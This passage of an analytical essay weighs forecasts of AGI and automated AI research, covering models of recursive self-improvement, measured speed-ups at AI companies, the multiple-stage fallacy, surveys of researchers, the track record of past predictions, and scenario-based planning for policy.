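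This version of the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. Suppose that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that R is the square root of their product. If AI labour rises in proportion to A but the number of chips stays the same, R rises only with the square root of A. Growth then accelerates only if λ is more than twice β, so it no longer accelerates with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5. Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would restore some of the acceleration. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about how much millions of AI researchers could get done with a limited supply of chips.

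*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. A better training method doesn't raise productivity until researchers have trained a model with it and started using that model. The paper also treats the whole organisation, including its human staff, as the system that improves itself. In this account, the feedback can begin before AI works alone, but only the part of the gain that remains after the whole development process counts.

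### The work that AI doesn't speed up

A simpler calculation shows why impressive results on individual tasks can have a modest effect overall. Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, which is only about 3.6 times faster. The unautomated work takes up 20 of those 28 days, or 71%. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

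OpenAI expects the same effect and warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* identifies checking as a likely bottleneck, because human review will hold back development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI's release of a large set of AI-generated mathematical results in October 2026 is a small example. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

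The other candidate is research judgement, the ability to choose problems and recognise when an approach is a dead end. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI now does well. If people spend their time only on choosing directions, each of them can direct far more work. This is a good argument for a large speed-up but not an unlimited one. Someone still has to choose, and running ten times as many experiments produces less than ten times the progress if most of the extra ones weren't worth running.

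### Trials and surveys

METR has produced the most careful evidence on whether AI speeds up skilled programmers, starting with a study in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed they had taken 20% less, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

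The models in that trial are long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. By then METR had trouble finding people who would agree to work without AI, and some participants held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for, so the true benefit was probably larger than the trial measured. Recruiting a control group will get harder as AI becomes more useful.

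Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If the staff overestimated as much as the programmers in METR's first trial, the true figure would be about 2.7 times. METR reviewed a different Anthropic survey that May and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

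Anthropic's records of its engineers' work are also hard to interpret. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Its repeated tests are more informative. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

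In another test, Anthropic's agents worked on the open problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

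Anthropic has also tried to test models' judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the researcher had gone wrong in every case, these scores don't mean that models have better judgement than researchers, and the improvement over five months is more interesting.

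### The speed of a whole company

METR tried to measure the speed-up across Anthropic as a whole. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the study and interviewed about fifteen employees. They found that Anthropic's capability scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When they included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

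A twofold speed-up may require a much larger one in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows at the old rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. (These figures follow if methods used to provide between two thirds and a half of the growth.)
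2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for methods, which gives 4 to 9 for labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing merely to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, she arrives at a labour speed-up of roughly 10.

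Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, by which she means that researchers get ten days' work done in a day. She thinks no amount of hiring could have achieved this. If the speed-up continues to compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The reasoning is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the starting number. If the true overall speed-up is 1.4, better methods have to arrive only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and squaring that gives a labour speed-up of about 3 before the third step. Other evidence points to a figure below 10. In August, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, counted by the time the work would take humans. Even if that part took no time, people would have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast to reach a tenfold speed-up.

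OpenAI's survey suggests a still lower figure. Its median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and OpenAI's researchers may differ from Anthropic's, but people with a tenfold speed-up would probably give up more than 40% of their team to keep it. A real acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, and a labour speed-up of between 2 and 5 times fits more of the evidence than a tenfold one.

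The difference matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much, provided that automation plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

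### What could slow it down

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe four routes, which can operate at the same time, from AGI to systems more capable than large human organisations: more scale, new designs, large groups of agents and recursive improvement. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, the product of cheaper hardware (a factor of 1.5), more spending (2.5) and better algorithms (3). Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

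Several obstacles could prevent this from producing an equally large rise in abilities. Each step in capability may need many times more effective compute than the last, in which case exponential growth in effective compute would produce only steady progress. This applies to the feedback model too, because A measures how efficient software is, not what it can do. More advanced systems may also need far more compute to run, and research and simulations will compete with customers for the same chips. High-quality data could run short, though Genewein and colleagues think training on data from the models' own interactions may solve this fairly smoothly. Present methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade.

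Genewein and colleagues expect such frictions to turn any runaway growth into an S-curve well before it becomes infinite, but nobody knows when the slowdown would come. Anthropic adds chip factories and electricity grids to the possible constraints, but thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the trends it can measure has slowed yet. This is weak evidence, since growth along an S-curve looks exponential until shortly before it slows. AI could also remove some frictions more easily than others, since it can write better training code in an afternoon but a chip factory takes years to build.

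Even if the best models stopped improving, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual fall, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Most of that fall comes from better algorithms. If only hardware improved, the same task would cost about $17 million after ten years.

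## Whether a staged plan can be read as a forecast

OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 is a plan with a date attached. To treat such a date as a forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely each stage is to succeed and how long it will take, then combine the estimates. It is easy to combine them incorrectly, which can make AGI look either too near or too far away.

### The arithmetic of a chain

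If a plan has five stages, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. An author who is this confident in each stage should therefore think the whole plan will probably fail.

Dates have a similar problem. Take three stages, each with a median length of one year. It is tempting to add them up and promise the result in three years, but a stage can overrun by several years and can't finish more than one year early. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, describes this lopsided risk. If the standard deviation of that curve, σ, is 1, a stage has about a two-thirds chance of taking between four months and two years nine months. Its average length is

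e<sup>σ²/2</sup> = e<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 1.65 years

so three independent stages take 4.9 years on average. The median for the total is about four years, and the chance of finishing within three is only about one in three. The promised date is too early even though the author wasn't optimistic about any single stage.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The same arithmetic can make almost anything look unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example. In August 2015 the American statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. On Silver's numbers he then had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

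One upset doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the 25% looks too low. A candidate who has won four stages is probably much stronger than Silver had assumed, so his chances at the next stage should rise. Trump also won so many delegates that he could skip the last stage, a contested convention.

Both points apply to AI. If a company succeeds at the first of five stages, its methods and money are more likely to be good enough for the second. If the stages have chances of 80%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 95%, each assuming that the earlier stages have succeeded, the plan has a 62% chance of success instead of 33%. An unrelated approach with a 20% chance of reaching the goal would also raise the overall chance, from the original 33% to 46%.

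Correlation affects dates differently. If the three one-year stages all run fast or slow together, the median total does come to three years, but the range is wider. There is then a one-in-ten chance of finishing within ten months and a one-in-ten chance of taking almost eleven years or more.

Yudkowsky, whom Arbital quotes, calls the method "doomed" and advises people not to use it. That goes too far. Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier stages have happened. The trouble is that people tend to choose middling numbers, so a sceptic can push the answer towards zero by listing more stages. (An enthusiast can do the opposite by listing many separate routes to the same outcome.)

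Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, applied the method to AGI with unusual care. They counted AGI as transformative only if it did nearly all valuable work, including physical work, on a large scale and at human cost or less.

| What must happen by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
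| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

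Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4%. They expected critics to call this method a fallacy, and they admitted that multiplying so many probabilities almost guarantees a low answer. But they estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they thought war and regulation would become more likely in a world close to AGI.

Even so, the result is very sensitive to its inputs. The 16% for running costs assumes that the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central figure. A reader might also keep the 60% for algorithms but believe that such good algorithms would make the later steps easier. If that reader gives the next four steps 80%, 50%, 85% and 80%, and the chances of avoiding each possible derailment 85%, 95%, 85%, 95% and 97%, the answer is about 10%,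 roughly 25 times as high. None of those numbers is outlandish. A long chain like this is a good way to find out which step two people disagree about, but the final number deserves much less trust.

In the 1980s, anyone who multiplied the chances of Lenat's three stages for Cyc would have been right to doubt that it would ever learn mostly by reading. But the same product would have been far too low as an estimate of the chance that some machine would learn this way, because language models skipped his first stage.

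### Ninety-five old predictions

Past predictions also help in judging how far to trust a date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which estimated when AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint of a range. The dates varied widely, often by fifty years. About a third of the predictions they classed as expert (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to seem important, though the forecaster may have retired by then. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

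Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date instead, so Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong re-sorted the data, 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless repeated the original finding in 2026.

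The data also included entries that didn't seem to be about general AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version that removes them, leaving only 65 predictions. After these corrections, forecasters still disagree and still favor dates a couple of decades away, but the data no longer provide evidence that experts know no more than anyone else.

Famous failed predictions such as Simon's can also give a false idea of what most early researchers believed. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* discusses a survey of 63 researchers by the British computer scientist Donald Michie in the early 1970s. Those researchers weren't much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys, although Michie seems to have offered them no answer choices between 20 and 50 years.

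### What researchers say in surveys

A survey records typical opinions as well as those of the most outspoken researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. Their median estimate of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the median was 2060, and it had moved by only one year in the six years before that.

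ChatGPT's release between the two surveys probably explains much of the jump. But researchers changed their estimates for the distant goal far more than for the steps towards it. The estimates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

The surveyed researchers' date for the full automation of labour also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but it was still 69 years later than their date for machines that can do every task. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the later date requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect it is partly the wording of the questions, which has a strong effect elsewhere in the survey. Researchers asked for the year in which the chance of machine superiority at every task would reach 50% put it 17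 years away, while the answers of those asked for the chance by fixed years implied 34 years.

The survey also asked researchers to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, with 91 mentions compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners. Three years later, AI was writing much of its developers' code and proving new theorems, so these researchers had the order of the stages almost backwards.

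Because these framing effects are so large, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead of a median. It reports that AI researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but likely (80%) to be feasible by 2103. This 55-year range is little help in planning a budget, but it represents the researchers' beliefs more fairly than a median does.

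A newer survey gives similar dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). It defined AGI as a system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that AGI exists, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2047.

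These dates assume that it happens before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the date by which the experts gave it a 50% chance moves to the late 2050s. Kokotajlo's median that April was about mid-2029, so well-informed people's forecasts differed by more than twenty years in the same month.

### Which way forecasters have erred lately

Nobody can check the AGI dates yet, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

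| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
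| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most benchmarks and worse on the last two questions. They expected about three times as much public concern as there was, but only about half the revenue. They started from an outdated revenue figure of $4.7 billion, and many of them assumed two- to threefold growth. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, that would have given at most about $19 billion, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

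Half of these forecasters expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their predictions for 2025 were about as accurate as those of forecasters who expected such machines later. Success at predicting benchmark results a year ahead is therefore weak evidence of who is right about when AGI will arrive.

In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Participants also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' estimate was 1% and the experts' was 9%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

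The 2026 panel's forecasts have also been too slow. In spring, the median expert expected the best model to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks of 3 hours 24 minutes by the end of the year. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey had closed. The median expert expected models to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030. If horizons at 80% success are still about a fifth of those at 50%, GPT-6 Astra had reached eight hours at 80% success by November 2026.

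The largest error was in mathematics. The researchers of 2023 thought AI was 27 years away from solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI in November 2026.

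Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why AI is hard to predict. They distinguished progress by "grind", meaning a lot of hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People forecast grind fairly well, but nobody knew how to forecast a proof of the hypothesis. The distinction is less useful now because developers have used grind to build machines that produce insights, at least in mathematics.

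Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about institutions, expecting them to act sooner than they did. State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its one-year predictions since 2018, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. With half credit for partial hits, its predictions up to 2024 scored 75% on what companies would build and sell, but 38% on investment and on geopolitics. Many of the missed predictions were too early. In 2018, for instance, it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022.

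Forecasters have lately tended to expect technical achievements later than they happened, and public concern, deals and political decisions earlier. Exceptions include revenue and *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures for 2025. Taking ten years off every AGI date to correct for this tendency would be rash, because most definitions of AGI also require abilities that are harder to score than a proof.

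### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

A forecast can also be accurate because people acted on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years. By 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, was basing a national technology roadmap on this trend. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and test equipment, which come from different companies and have to be ready at about the same time. The roadmap gave these companies a common schedule. Each chipmaker also knew it would fall behind if it missed the schedule and its rivals didn't. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

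Forecasts of AGI already work like this to some extent, attracting money and talented people and leading companies to order chips and power stations years in advance. But chipmakers had numerical targets, and for decades they had a fair idea of how to reach the next one by making components smaller. No supplier can prepare a part for continual learning, and AI companies keep their best methods secret, whereas the chipmakers published their roadmap. A shared forecast can therefore lead companies to build the computing power it assumes without producing the intelligence it predicts. Japan's Fifth Generation project similarly met its hardware targets but stalled on applications.

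A forecast of AGI can also defeat itself. If a frightening scenario leads governments to slow development, its dates will be wrong, and nobody will know whether they would otherwise have been right. Forecasters can partly avoid this by giving separate dates with and without a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because officials can't tell from a probability alone whether anything they do would change it.

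### Companies as forecasters and judges

An AI company that needs capital has a reason to predict AGI soon. It may also have a reason to report some milestones late. For example, evidence that the pace of progress has doubled may please Anthropic's investors but also create new obligations under its safety policy. The likely direction of a company's bias therefore depends on which milestone a claim concerns.

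The measurements can also be biased. In 2025 Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its model Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. Sarma and colleagues also cite evidence that developers often report scores obtained with non-standard prompts and that outside testers often get lower scores. Prediction markets can be biased too, because someone with a large stake in AI could move the price of a thinly traded question about AGI fairly cheaply.

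Still, suspicion of companies can make forecasts less accurate. Some forecasters in the 2025 survey expected companies to hide high scores on Cybench, since a model good at hacking invites scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason the forecasters underestimated the result by 20 points.

A company's judgment of its own milestone, such as OpenAI's of its "research intern", would be weak evidence even if the company had no stake in the answer. Outside testing is the best remedy, but Armstrong and Sotala suggest an easier check, in which readers imagine the same argument coming from a different author, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury, and see whether it still convinces them.

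### Whether capability is the right thing to forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that most roadmaps concentrate on the wrong variable, because even if every date for AGI were right, the economic effects could still be decades away. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) they compare AI with electricity. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took two to four decades across American manufacturing. Similarly, a company can use a chatbot tomorrow but may need years to reorganise its work, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes.

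ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months don't refute this, because signing up is easy. Alexander Bick and colleagues estimated that in August 2024 about 39% of working-age Americans used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues still saw no effect in aggregate economic statistics. They note that people who expect slow adoption and people who expect fast adoption can both accept this, since electricity also took a long time to show up in the statistics.

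Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now call AI transformative, expect fast progress in capabilities and take the automation of AI research seriously, though they don't assume it leads to superintelligence. They still think people and organisations will determine how quickly AI's effects occur. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This fits the forecasting record fairly well, since the largest underestimate was in mathematics, where answers can often be checked.

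The best reply is that earlier technologies couldn't help with their own adoption. An electric motor can't redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI could rewrite a company's old software, learn its procedures and train its staff. Adopting it might be more like hiring an employee than rebuilding a factory. Even so, a medical regulator won't necessarily approve a product faster because AI wrote the application, and customers may take years to trust it.

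The reply is strongest when applied to AI companies. They can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it, so a feedback loop could make a lot of progress before most other businesses notice. Criminals don't need to reorganise much to use new models either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt early dates for mass unemployment or explosive growth, but a much weaker reason to doubt them for automated AI research or dangerous hacking.

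### Scenarios with triggers

Sarma and colleagues at RAND conclude that officials should use AGI forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan because it is plausible and would matter enormously, even though people disagree about how likely it is. They argue that governments should likewise prepare for several AI futures, including ones in which AGI arrives early, and decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

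The evidence needed to act depends on the policy. Security measures should respond when someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if no product uses it yet. Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, provided governments have built the programmes beforehand. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

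By the end of 2026, both triggers were close enough to being met to show how hard they are to apply. At the recent rate of doubling, models will reach a time horizon of two working weeks in about January 2027. But that horizon is the length of task they complete half the time, and the trigger doesn't specify a success rate. Whether the second trigger has been met depends on how one measures AI's share of research. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or about 76% of the combined hours, which would meet the trigger. That same month, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development, which is only about halfway to it.

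Sarma and colleagues partly foresaw this. They warn against automatic "trip wires" because policy changed little when AI passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and because people argue about what each threshold means when AI reaches it. They prefer to use their indicators as a basis for regular discussion. This is realistic, but it also makes it easy for officials to do nothing. A sensible compromise would be to require a review whenever AI reaches a threshold, without fixing the response in advance.

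The advice has other limits. Planners with a fixed budget can't prepare equally for everything, so they need at least rough probabilities. As Sarma and colleagues acknowledge, the argument that it is better to prepare too early than too late can justify almost any expense. On the shortest timelines, many of their proposed institutions wouldn't be ready in time. Language models also wrote most of the RAND text. The researchers checked it repeatedly but missed the spreadsheet error in the old predictions and the survey's instruction to ignore adoption.

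Perhaps the most serious drawback of treating a roadmap as a scenario is that nobody can mark it wrong. State of AI Report applies a stricter rule to itself: "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". An author who publishes a roadmap as a scenario avoids that test, and readers lose their main way of learning whom to trust. Officials can follow RAND's advice and still ask the author for a probability and a date for each stage.
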